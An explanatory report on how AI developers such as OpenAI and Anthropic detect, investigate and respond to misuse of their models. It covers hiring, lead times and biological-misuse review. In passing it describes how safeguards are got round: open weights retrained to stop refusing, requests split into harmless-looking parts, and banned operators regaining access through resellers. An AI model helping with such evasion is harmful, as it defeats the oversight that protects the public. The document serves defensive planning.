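# Building incident-response and threat-intelligence capacity at AI developers before it is needed

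## What does responding to AI misuse involve?

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to AI models. Most customers use these models for ordinary work, but some people use them for fraud, computer break-ins or weapons research. *Misuse* means using an AI model to cause harm or to break the developer's rules. *Incident response* is the organised work of detecting, containing, investigating and reporting a harmful event. It overlaps with *threat intelligence*, which means finding out who is misusing a service, how and why, so that staff can stop those people and recognise them again.

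*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a wide range of operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They covered cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams, biological misuse, conventional weapons development and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). The people behind them included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals and commercial spyware vendors. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they are a poor guide to ordinary misuse.

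### Why it matters who runs the model

A developer can respond to misuse because users normally don't have their own copy of the model. It runs on servers that the developer owns or rents, and users send prompts and receive answers through accounts. The developer's staff and software can examine this traffic, trace it to an account and close that account.

The developer loses this power once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone can then copy the weights, run them on private hardware and retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. When OpenAI released two open-weight models on 5 August 2025, it wrote in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could retrain them for harm and that it could then neither add safeguards nor revoke access. OpenAI therefore had to test for this risk before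 release, so it retrained the larger model for biological, chemical and cyber misuse. It concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for "High" capability.

In *Deployment corrections*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) left open models out of their proposals for the same reason. They noted that theft of the weights would also end the developer's control. They saw a partial substitute for that control in cloud companies, whose machines run most large deployments. A cloud company could trace who rented the machines and shut them down, though this would not reach someone running a small model at home.

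### Filters and the work behind them

Developers stop many harmful answers without involving an investigator, by training models to refuse dangerous requests and using filters to check prompts and answers during the conversation. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns a ChatGPT user or blocks the answer when its tools detect a problem, and bans the account only in very limited circumstances.

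Blocking an answer ends one exchange, but the user keeps the account and can rephrase the request, break it into harmless-looking pieces or take it to another company's model. Response staff try to establish what that person is doing across many conversations. Blocking and investigation overlap, because a blocked prompt may be the first sign of a serious case and an investigation may lead to a better filter.

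### From the first flag to the review

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes its procedure as detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. OpenAI's accounts of its own enforcement add triage and appeals. Together, these give a sequence of eight steps: flag, triage, investigate, link accounts, ban, repair, report and review.

Most flags come from software. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI's detection tools include classifiers (programs that score text for signs of a violation), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files. OpenAI also takes reports from users and outsiders, according to *Transparency & content moderation*, and Anthropic gets leads from intelligence partners and public sources as well. Software mostly finds what people have programmed or trained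 it to find, so detection depends on written rules and on examples from earlier investigations.

*Triage* means sorting flagged activity by seriousness to decide what a person must examine first. The volume makes this unavoidable. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page. (Anthropic can also act against users who break its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, so this figure is not a count of dangerous people.) O'Brien and colleagues divide alerts into real incidents, approved activity such as a security test, and false alarms. If the threshold for an alert is too low, staff come to assume that every alert is false, and if it is too high, they miss serious cases. Whoever sets the threshold needs to hear from investigators which flags did not turn out to be real incidents.

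An investigator then works out whether the activity is misuse. A request to translate a message, modify some code or create a website may be innocent or part of a crime, and OpenAI wrote in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that a meaningful share of threat activity falls into this "gray zone". Its reviewers therefore read the surrounding conversation and look at behaviour over time before they dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it. OpenAI has a dedicated team of analysts, investigators and security engineers. Anthropic's investigators belong to a Safeguards team that, according to *Building safeguards for Claude*, includes policy, enforcement, data science and engineering staff. Investigators need a way to triage cases so that the caseload stays manageable. They also need secure access to user records, a legal basis for reading them and, in technical cases, help from somebody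 who knows the subject.

Most organised groups use more than one account, so investigators look for others that belong to the same operation and, where the evidence allows, for the people behind them. The account holder may not be the attacker. Anthropic describes extortionists who stole an API key, the credential that lets a customer's software reach a model, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Linking accounts takes time, which conflicts with the wish to act at once. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a defender sometimes gains by leaving an attacker unaware while it learns who the attacker is and how to keep them out. The harm may continue during that time.

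The ban is part of *account enforcement*, which covers warnings, restrictions, suspensions, bans and appeals. OpenAI says it aims to revoke access as soon as it establishes a bannable offence, and that it may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. If investigators fail to link all of a group's accounts, the group carries on from the ones they missed. A poor investigation can also cut off an innocent customer, who can regain access only through a working appeals process.

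Closing an account does not fix the weakness that its owner exploited. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which limits the immediate damage, from remediation, which fixes the cause. If a user gets a model's help with designing a pathogen, disabling the account may contain the incident, unless the design is already circulating. Remediation means changing the model or its safeguards so that the next user cannot get the same help. It takes longer because engineers must experiment and test that the repair works and breaks nothing else. They also need the investigators' findings in a usable form. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers and widened its detection to cover the high-risk behaviour it had found.

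Reports to outsiders matter because one company rarely sees a whole operation. OpenAI wrote in the February 2026 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and not always to one AI model. A developer can share indicators, which are traces such as account names or web addresses, so that other companies can search their own services for them. It may also send the police a *referral*, which is a report about a user that the police did not request. OpenAI says it notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. A useful report requires a sound investigation, legal clearance and a recipient who knows what to do with it.

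In the review, staff ask why the defences missed the case and change the detection rules and response plans accordingly. They can only do this if colleagues kept records at every earlier step.

### A scam network in Cambodia

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, published on 31 July 2026, describes a Cambodia-based network that had used ChatGPT to run several kinds of fraud at once. The first lead came from the messaging service WhatsApp, and OpenAI did not say whether its own detectors had already flagged any of the accounts. Much of what the network asked for, such as translated messages, staff announcements and job advertisements, would have looked ordinary in isolation.

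Investigators found people using dating personas to draw targets into fake cryptocurrency and gold investments. Others in the network offered fake gambling bonuses or posed as police officers demanding fines. Members of the network also generated images of forged passports and legal notices. Some accounts held records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. The fraud case had become a possible human trafficking case, and some of the people typing the messages might be victims, although OpenAI could not determine any individual's circumstances.

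OpenAI linked the accounts into one coordinated network, which it said was "very likely" in Cambodia and "likely" in or around the city of Poipet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026), published three days later, names Preah Sihanouk province, a different part of the country. Location is often the least certain part of such findings, but the bans did not depend on it.

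OpenAI banned the scammers' accounts, took unspecified steps to make it harder for them to return, and passed indicators to industry partners and "relevant authorities", which it did not name. It did not report fixing any particular safeguard or reviewing why the first lead came from WhatsApp. The scammers' messages suggested that they had hundreds of targets and that some individuals lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these figures.

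The case shows the order of the steps but not how long they took. OpenAI dated the disruption only to "earlier this year" and did not publish the dates of WhatsApp's tip or the bans, so outsiders cannot calculate how long the network kept its access after the tip.

### An early plan for responding after release

O'Brien and colleagues published their framework on 30 September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release. They argued that testing before release would never catch every danger, partly because users and researchers keep finding ways to get more capability out of a released model. They concluded that developers should be able to quickly restrict a model already in use, and adapted a four-stage process from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's computer-security guidance.

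Preparation is the first and most important stage. The developer works out which harms are plausible, decides what evidence will trigger action, writes a response plan, and settles who may make each decision. It also agrees fallbacks with customers who could be harmed if the service stopped. In the monitoring and analysis stage, staff collect data on the model's use, triage alerts and escalate the serious ones. Execution covers alerting authorities and partners, containing the incident and starting on a remedy. Recovery and follow-up covers deciding to restore service, notifying customers and searching for the root cause.

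The restrictions themselves, which O'Brien and colleagues call deployment corrections, run from the narrow to the drastic:

| Correction | Examples |
|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block a person or group; admit only approved users |
| Limits on frequency of access | Cap prompts per hour, or the number of users or applications |
| Capability restrictions | Filter outputs; reduce how much text the model can process at once; stop users from retraining it |
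| Use restrictions | Prohibit high-stakes applications; cut the model off from other software |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model from the market; power it off; delete it |

A developer can combine these, and can set some to take effect automatically where a human decision would come too late. One of the paper's invented scenarios shows why the authority to act has to be assigned in advance. A model starts to misbehave between one and two in the morning, and by five the staff on duty have determined that the problem is serious. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without waiting for them.

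That scenario requires a team that is on duty, trained and authorised to act, and O'Brien and colleagues advised developers to establish or expand dedicated teams in advance. They modelled these teams on the security operations centre, a group that typically monitors an organisation's systems around the clock, but thought that existing trust and safety teams might do much of the work. They expected leading developers to have some of the tools already, but knew of no evidence that these would suffice in a catastrophe. A companion paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), compared the voluntary commitments leading developers made in July 2023 with established risk frameworks, and listed monitoring and incident response after release among the gaps.

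*Deployment corrections* bases its proposals on analogy. Its AI scenarios are fictional, and there was no track record of developers' response teams to measure. The paper gives more attention to withdrawing a dangerous model than to pursuing the people who misuse one, though most of the cases OpenAI and Anthropic have since published are about the latter. It is also frank about the incentives against acting. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had come to depend on either. Withdrawal would be much more expensive for a company with thousands of businesses built on its model.

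### Lead time and warning time

O'Brien and colleagues give no figure for the *lead time*, which is the time from the decision to build a capacity until it works. The *warning time* runs from the first credible sign of a dangerous capability until people can misuse it. If the lead time is longer than the warning time, a developer that waits for the sign will not have the capacity ready in time. *Standing capacity* means staff, systems and agreements kept ready before an incident, while *surge capacity* is extra help that a developer can add during one.

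Five parts of the capacity each take time to set up. Staff must be able to triage, investigate and link accounts. Biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate or accidental harm from pathogens and toxins, needs specialists who can tell a student's question about a virus from a step towards a weapon. Enforcement systems must carry out bans, detect banned users who return and process appeals. Legal arrangements determine which conversations staff may read, what they may keep and who they may disclose it to. The last part is the *liaison channel*, a named contact with agreed procedures for exchanging information between a developer and an authority.

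## Who has to be hired, and how long does a working team take to form?

Several specialists work on a serious misuse case, and most of them could not do one another's jobs. OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about these staff, but their job advertisements list the duties and the experience they want. The people they hire may not match those descriptions.

### The people on a case

Enforcement analysts examine flagged content and accounts, decide what action to take, and escalate anything novel, ambiguous or severe, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026). They also tell engineers where the detection software was wrong. Anthropic wants people who understand how attackers write malware or exploit weaknesses and who have already reviewed many cases. It divides this work by type of harm, and within three days it also published *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst,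 Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026).

Threat investigators handle cases that need more than a decision on one account. According to Anthropic's *Technical Cyber Threat Investigator*, they track hostile groups across the open and dark web, develop signals for finding them on Claude, write intelligence reports, and maintain relationships with governments and other companies' investigators. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator* covers violence and terrorism. The investigator responds to urgent threats to life, including ones that OpenAI's existing tools missed, and briefs senior leaders on them.

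Investigators depend on engineers, because nobody can link accounts without searchable records of what each account did. Anthropic has advertised for an engineer to build searchable audit logs, bring in outside data and work with investigators to reduce false positives. OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator* does both jobs, investigating cases and writing small tools, such as data pipelines and reusable templates, that let colleagues handle more cases than they could by hand.

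Investigators who know the relevant language and region can notice evidence that others would miss. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts whose operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese. One user called a set of social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments. Other prompts used the vocabulary of China's public security system. OpenAI treated this wording as evidence about whom the operators worked for, although it could not establish their exact employer. Software can translate such phrases, but an investigator still has to recognise them as evidence.

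Legal staff handle contact with the police. OpenAI's *Emergency Threat & Law Enforcement Response Specialist* assesses police demands for user data, emergency requests, and cases that investigators think OpenAI should refer. A more senior post, OpenAI's *Violence Risk & Legal Response Lead* (2026), sets the thresholds for those referrals. This post is in the legal team, but OpenAI wanted an expert in assessing violent threats and did not ask for a law degree.

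Finally, the team needs someone on duty at all hours. OpenAI's *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* works rotating shifts, including nights and holidays, and manages incidents that need a difficult policy or legal judgement. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one such post staffed at all times takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, even without allowing for illness or holidays. OpenAI spreads some of the work across time zones, and its *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst* works a weekend shift in Singapore.

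The experience these companies ask for is considerable:

| Post | Experience asked for | Advertised base pay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, violence risk and legal response lead | 15 years or more | $216,000–240,000 |
| OpenAI, abuse investigator for violence and terrorism | 12 years or more, and a second language | $288,000–425,000 |
| OpenAI, emergency threat and police response specialist | 8 years or more | $165,000–230,000 |
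| OpenAI, technical abuse investigator | 5 years investigating and 4 on technical projects | $158,400–425,000 |
| OpenAI, on-call incident analyst | 5 years or more | $189,000–210,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber enforcement analyst | Security background and high-volume review; no set number of years | $285,000–330,000 |
| Anthropic, cyber threat investigator | Record of tracking hostile groups; no set number of years | $230,000–290,000 |

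Nobody has long experience of investigating chatbot misuse, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so developers recruit people trained elsewhere. OpenAI lists police work, special operations, crisis response and social work as suitable backgrounds for its violence investigator. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, previously built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and worked on threat intelligence at Google, according to his RSA Conference speaker profile. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, previously held senior posts at the research firm Graphika and at Meta, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025).

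A generous salary can move someone who can do this work from one employer to another within weeks or months, but it does not increase the number of people who can do it. If several developers discovered the same need at the same time, they would bid for many of the same candidates.

### How the OpenAI and Anthropic teams grew

OpenAI's head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023, and the company never filled the vacancy. By December, after about five months of searching, it had given up looking for a successor, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a news item that relays reporting by The Information. OpenAI replaced the division with three teams, called Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness.

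OpenAI published its first threat report in February 2024, the month Nimmo joined. By March it had a head of intelligence and investigations and was hiring a manager to expand the investigations team and extend its work to new kinds of abuse. About three months after Nimmo arrived, OpenAI published his findings on propaganda operations linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel, according to a Sun Journal profile that October. He was then still "one of only a handful" of full-time threat investigators at OpenAI, a far smaller team than Meta's, but the company had uncovered 20 operations and deceptive networks that year.

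Those three months are the closest thing in the public record to a measured start-up time for an investigator, but the case was unusually favourable. Nimmo had studied influence operations full-time since 2014 and speaks seven languages, including Russian. He also joined a company that already had investigators and had just published a report. A less experienced recruit, or the first investigator at a smaller developer, would probably need longer.

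Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security policy and partnerships, told the Sun Journal that a team should start early and build its "muscle memory" while its opponents are still making stupid mistakes, because otherwise it will not catch sophisticated opponents. This is an insider's opinion with no experiment behind it, but it is plausible, because an investigator who has worked through clumsy operations knows which records to search and which colleagues to call when a better-hidden one appears.

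Anthropic's record begins a little earlier, with a job posting for a *Trust and Safety Threat Investigator* (2023) that was open by 11 May 2023. Anthropic set no minimum years of experience and called familiarity with detecting abusive users "a plus". The person hired would draft the company's detection and response processes, which suggests that many did not yet exist. Anthropic was recruiting again in February 2025, this time for a *Technical Threat Investigator*, and published its first threat report the following month. By August, Anthropic (2025) was describing Threat Intelligence as a dedicated team.

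The first report came 22 months after the first known advertisement, but the team's lead time could have been longer or shorter. Anthropic must have decided to hire before it advertised, and nobody outside knows how long before. Its investigators may also have been working well for a year or more before the company published anything. The report shows only that Anthropic could carry out investigations of this kind by March 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic was still advertising for cyber investigators who would help "build out our threat intelligence program" and could create processes from the ground up, so it evidently did not think the job was finished three years after it began.

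The harms covered in a company's report are an uncertain guide to its team's skills. Anthropic covered seven areas of harm in its September 2026 report. OpenAI's June 2026 report covered only influence operations, yet the company described the Cambodian scam network a month later and was employing or seeking specialists in violence, terrorism and child safety. OpenAI has also advertised for an investigator of risks from AI self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to build more capable ones. It asked for at least six years of investigative or research experience, although there can be very few past cases of this kind to learn from.

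Neither company regularly publishes how many people do this work. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, put the number working on safety at about 200 in May 2026, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. That total includes people who train models and test them before release, so only some of them can be investigators. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, with most new hires in product development, engineering, research and sales, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, had to rely on a rough estimate of safety staffing across the leading companies.

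Outsiders cannot work out investigators' caseloads without headcounts. A conference talk by Klein, listed by the security training organisation SANS, drew on nearly 600 banned actors over twelve months. That is roughly 50 a month, which might be manageable for a team of forty but far too many for a team of five.

A team can also become less effective after it has formed. OpenAI dissolved Superalignment, one of the three teams it had announced in 2023, and later broke up another, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. Even if the people stay at the company, their colleagues have to relearn who decides what. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not named the senior staff who would now judge whether a model had reached a critical level of risk.

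### How long the posts stay open

Dated copies of job advertisements give a rough measure of how long these companies spend recruiting. OpenAI's *Technical Abuse Investigator* (2026) went up on 28 January and was still on the company's site in early June. OpenAI's *Abuse Investigator* (2026), a New York post, stayed on an outside job board for longer. Anthropic's cyber investigator post was listed the longest. The company was advertising it by mid-December 2025, and another job site still carried it the following July.

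| Post | Earliest dated listing | Last dated copy still open | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cyber threat investigator | mid-December 2025 | 15 July 2026 | about 210 |
| OpenAI, abuse investigator, New York | 11 March 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 135 |
| OpenAI, technical abuse investigator | 28 January 2026 | 4 June 2026 | 127 |
| Anthropic, enforcement analyst, integrity | 10 July 2026 | 4 September 2026 | 56 |
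| Anthropic, enforcement analyst, cyber | 10 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 53 |
| Anthropic, enforcement analyst, access controls | 13 July 2026 | 4 September 2026 | 53 |

These figures do not show that any single position was vacant for four or seven months. A company may hire several people through one advertisement, and Anthropic accepts applications for its cyber investigator post on a rolling basis. Outside job boards sometimes leave up advertisements for posts that employers have already filled. The three enforcement analyst listings are the most reliable because they come from Anthropic's own recruitment system, but they show only that recruitment was still open after about eight weeks.

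A closing date can be just as hard to interpret. OpenAI was advertising for an emergency threat specialist by 23 September 2025, according to a dated copy of its *Emergency Threat & Law Enforcement Response Specialist* (2025). It expected to take applications and hold interviews "through September", which left barely a week from that date. OpenAI had closed the post by 8 July 2026, but whether it hired someone in autumn 2025 or summer 2026 is not public.

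After accepting an offer, a recruit may have to give notice, pass background checks and relocate, and must then learn the company's products, data and rules for reading users' conversations. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how long a new investigator takes to start handling cases alone. Judging by their job advertisements, both hope to keep this period short by hiring people who need little supervision. OpenAI, for instance, wants threat-intelligence engineers who are comfortable working "with minimal oversight".

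OpenAI advertised two of the posts after an attacker who had used ChatGPT carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, on 10 February 2026. It was advertising *Abuse Investigator (Violent Activities)* by 14 March and posted the violence risk lead on 20 April, 69 days after the attack. The second advertisement was still on another job board in late May. Neither advertisement mentioned the attack, and OpenAI may have planned both posts beforehand. It had already been recruiting for emergency referrals in September 2025. But any specialist hired through the spring advertisements arrived too late to help with the Tumbler Ridge case.

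### What has to exist besides the people

Computer security has older guidance on setting up a response team. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which runs the long-established CERT programme, sets out eight steps in *Creating a Computer Security Incident Response Team*. The first five are to obtain management support, make a strategic plan, gather information, design the team's purpose and structure, and explain the design to the people it affects. The organisation hires and trains its first staff only in the sixth step, while also writing procedures and building a system to track incidents. The last two steps are to announce the team and evaluate it.

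The institute lets each organisation set its own timetable and asks planners whether theirs is realistic. The institute's sequence of steps still affects lead time, because several of the steps before hiring need senior managers' attention and agreement, which a bigger recruitment budget will not necessarily speed up. A developer with a security team could complete these steps faster, but it would still have to settle questions that an ordinary security team rarely faces, such as when an employee may read a customer's private conversation.

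### Facebook's missing Burmese speakers

Facebook's failure to hire enough Burmese-speaking reviewers is a precedent for AI developers. During the 2010s, Facebook became the main route to the internet for many people in Myanmar, and some users posted many calls for violence against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar*, a Reuters investigation (Stecklow, 2018), reported that in early 2015 the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing problematic posts, although activists had been warning it for years. In August 2017 the country's military began a campaign that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh.

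In April 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that the company was hiring dozens more Burmese-speaking reviewers. Facebook had more than 60 by June, many of them working for an outside contractor in Kuala Lumpur, and promised at least 100 by the end of the year. It had nearly reached that number by early November.

Facebook took more than three years to go from two reviewers to 60, but only about seven months to go from Zuckerberg's public promise to a team of roughly 100. Most of the delay came before the company committed itself. Facebook found these staff fairly quickly once it tried, which weakens the idea that they are impossible to find in a hurry. The case is still a strong argument for deciding early, because even seven months was far too long for people who had fled the previous summer.

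AI developers share some of Facebook's difficulty. Their products can spread through a country faster than the developers hire people who understand its languages and politics, and they need those people to supply examples for their detection software and correct its mistakes. Facebook's automatic tools struggled in Myanmar partly because many people there typed in a font encoding that did not follow the international standard, which somebody familiar with the country could have pointed out.

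The numbers apply less well to AI developers. Facebook needed many people to judge public posts in one language, and a contractor could train them in batches. A developer investigating a spyware vendor or a possible weapons plot needs fewer people with rarer skills, who must also be trusted with private conversations. Language models can now do much of the translation that Facebook lacked, which makes the shortage of speakers less severe. But activists in Myanmar could see the dangerous posts and complain about them, whereas usually only the user and the developer can see a conversation with a chatbot.

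## Why does biological misuse need its own specialists?

An experienced fraud investigator could read a scientist's entire conversation with an AI model and still not know whether it was dangerous. People designing a vaccine or a biological weapon both need to understand how a virus causes disease. Such knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning that people can apply it for good or for harm.

### Telling research from weapons work

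Most people who ask alarming questions about pathogens have ordinary reasons. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions", it found roughly 35 separate research efforts, most of them normal civilian science. The harmless share is presumably even higher among all the students, doctors and scientists who ask Claude about viruses.

This makes false alarms a serious problem even for a good filter. Suppose, for illustration, that ten out of a million conversations about biology are dangerous, and that the filter wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a hundred. Reviewers would receive about 10,000 false alarms and at most ten real cases.

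OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safety report for a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks, gives test results for a two-step system that monitors conversations about biology. One program picks out these conversations, and a second, slower model checks whether they contain help that OpenAI wants to block. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second model caught about 84% of what it should have caught, and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. These rates don't apply to everyday traffic, which contains far fewer hard cases. Biology experts had to label every example by hand before OpenAI could measure the rates.

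The rules behind such a filter also require judgement. OpenAI distinguishes between help that has almost no legitimate use, high-risk dual-use help that might contribute to a vaccine or a weapon, and general explanations that would not enable anyone to run an experiment. Someone has to decide where a new technique belongs and reconsider as the science changes.

A user who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking parts might ask for help with a literature review one week, data analysis the next and a funding application a month later. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Reviewers therefore have some time to notice a pattern, but they have to know which combinations of requests are worrying.

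A specialist weighs whether the stated purpose explains the detail the user wants, together with whether the user's institution is, for example, a university hospital or a military laboratory. The specialist also checks the files for signs that the user has access to a working laboratory and the organism itself, or that the project is only a plan, and estimates how much the model contributed beyond what the user could easily have found or done alone.

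Open malice is of limited use as a clue. Anthropic treats it as a sign that the user is unsophisticated, because a capable group would hide its aims. Some users may not know the aims of their own project, so reviewers can't settle a case by deciding that the user is sincere. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that they were doing basic or defensive science.

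### Five cases from 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five biological cases. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, and it does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

In the first case, in May 2026, a filter blocked a request to help write a grant application for research that could make a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous. The filter had stopped every related exchange, but Anthropic's staff kept investigating because the applicants appeared to be civilians yet planned to do the work at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed government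 authorities and the other AI companies affected, but the operator regained access within days. Later documents from the same research described the changes to the virus mainly as weakening it, and only someone who knows the field could judge whether that description was accurate.

That same month, Anthropic found that a researcher had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu over several weeks. The research might help health authorities recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but it could also create a dangerous strain. Filters on the stronger models had limited the researcher to older, weaker ones, and Anthropic judged that these had provided mostly clerical help. From labels in the research group's data, it also concluded that the group probably had physical samples of the virus. A reviewer needs laboratory experience to reach either conclusion confidently.

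The third account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers. One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the application focused on weakening a virus. But Anthropic notes that such research is equally useful to someone who wants to keep the virus dangerous.

The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. One researcher was looking for new painkillers and built a collection of molecules that included some with paralysing effects. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The filter let most of this work through because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons.

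Anthropic presents all these judgements as its own and does not say whether staff biologists or outside advisers made them. Outsiders can't check them because Anthropic withheld the necessary details. It describes the cases as evidence that state-linked scientists are doing significant dual-use research with Claude, and says they are not evidence that an attack is imminent.

Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on supported regions, and the users in the other three cases had also got around those rules. An enforcement analyst with no training in biology could have justified all five bans. Biological knowledge mattered more in deciding which accounts to investigate at length and what to tell the authorities. The decision to ban would have been harder if the same requests had come from a paying customer in a supported country, because Anthropic would have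 had to act on the biology alone.

### Why the safeguards of 2025 covered less

Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not meaningfully help a trained scientist with dangerous research. It was more worried about novices, so it aimed its filters at people trying to copy known weapons. By 2026 it could no longer give the same assurance about trained scientists, and it launched Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a much wider range of dual-use questions.

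In July 2025, OpenAI's main concern was also a novice with a known pathogen, but the experts it consulted added a second scenario, in which the model directly helps an expert. Both scenarios covered only known threats, whereas Anthropic's toxin cases involved new molecules.

The shift from novices to scientists makes the reviewer's job harder. A reviewer can catch a novice copying a known weapon by comparing the requests with an agreed list of dangerous agents and techniques, but no such list exists for new research. The definition of the danger is also still changing. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026.

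Wider filters also block more legitimate scientists, who then ask for exemptions. In 2025 Anthropic vetted exempted users by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it had followed Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its information. A year later the company had concluded that trusted-user programmes were the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* similarly offers "trusted developers" sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, a model for work on biological defence. Every such programme needs people who can assess applicants, and the developer will need many of the same people for investigations.

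### How long the preparations took

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, is the most clearly dated example of a developer preparing for biological misuse. Anthropic (2023) published its first ASL-3 commitments on 19 September 2023 and warned that they might become relevant "in the next year or two". It expected that meeting them would take substantial effort, investment and planning. It was already developing tests with outside experts, and it wanted specialists in these threats, rather than students or general scientists, to spend at least many dozens of hours on each topic.

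Anthropic activated the protections 20 months later, when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not established that the model needed them. It acted early to have the protections ready before they became necessary, and because it expected to have to improve them through use.

| Date | Developer | Step |
|---|---|---|
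| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic | Publishes its first ASL-3 commitments |
| Before mid-July 2024 | OpenAI | Begins the work behind its biological and chemical safeguards |
| After February 2025 | Anthropic | Having released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, decides to apply ASL-3 to its next top model |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Activates ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4 |
| 18 June 2025 | OpenAI | Announces that it expects coming models to reach "High" in biology |
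| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI | Treats ChatGPT agent as "High" |

Anthropic was able to go from its decision on the next model to activation in no more than about three months because it had already spent well over a year on the underlying work. The 20 months are not a minimum either, since a company that expects to need something within two years has little reason to finish it in six months, even if it might be able to under pressure.

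Besides recruiting biologists, Anthropic used these 20 months to build filters, set up payments for outsiders who reported weaknesses, and introduce more than 100 new controls, many of them to stop thieves from copying the model. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles but gave no equivalent figure for biosecurity. Neither Anthropic's account nor OpenAI's gives hiring dates for the specialists, so the lead time for staffing alone is unknown.

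OpenAI gave the public much less notice. Its *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) announced that coming models would probably reach the company's "High" threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help people with basic training create biological or chemical threats. Twenty-nine days later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as a High-capability model, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. A developer that began recruiting on the day of the announcement would almost certainly have been too late.

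OpenAI had already been working on biological and chemical safeguards for more than a year. People with master's degrees and doctorates in biology helped by creating and checking its test data. OpenAI had also put early versions of the safeguards on models still below the threshold, such as o3, to "work out the kinks in our human review workflows". This is good evidence for starting early, because reviewers learned from real conversations while mistakes were less dangerous. By July, the system for finding and banning users included human review "with biothreat experts", though OpenAI did not say how many there were or whether they were employees.

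OpenAI said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that it needed "near perfection" and that human reviewers had to catch harmful uses that automated detection missed.

Software repairs can be much quicker than assembling such a team. Anthropic estimated that it could often adjust its filters within one to ten days of discovering a weakness, while fixing a fundamental flaw might take weeks or months. Even a quick repair depends on what investigators have found. In its later *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic judged that ASL-3 had proved feasible and said it had kept improving the safeguards since their launch.

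### Where the specialists come from

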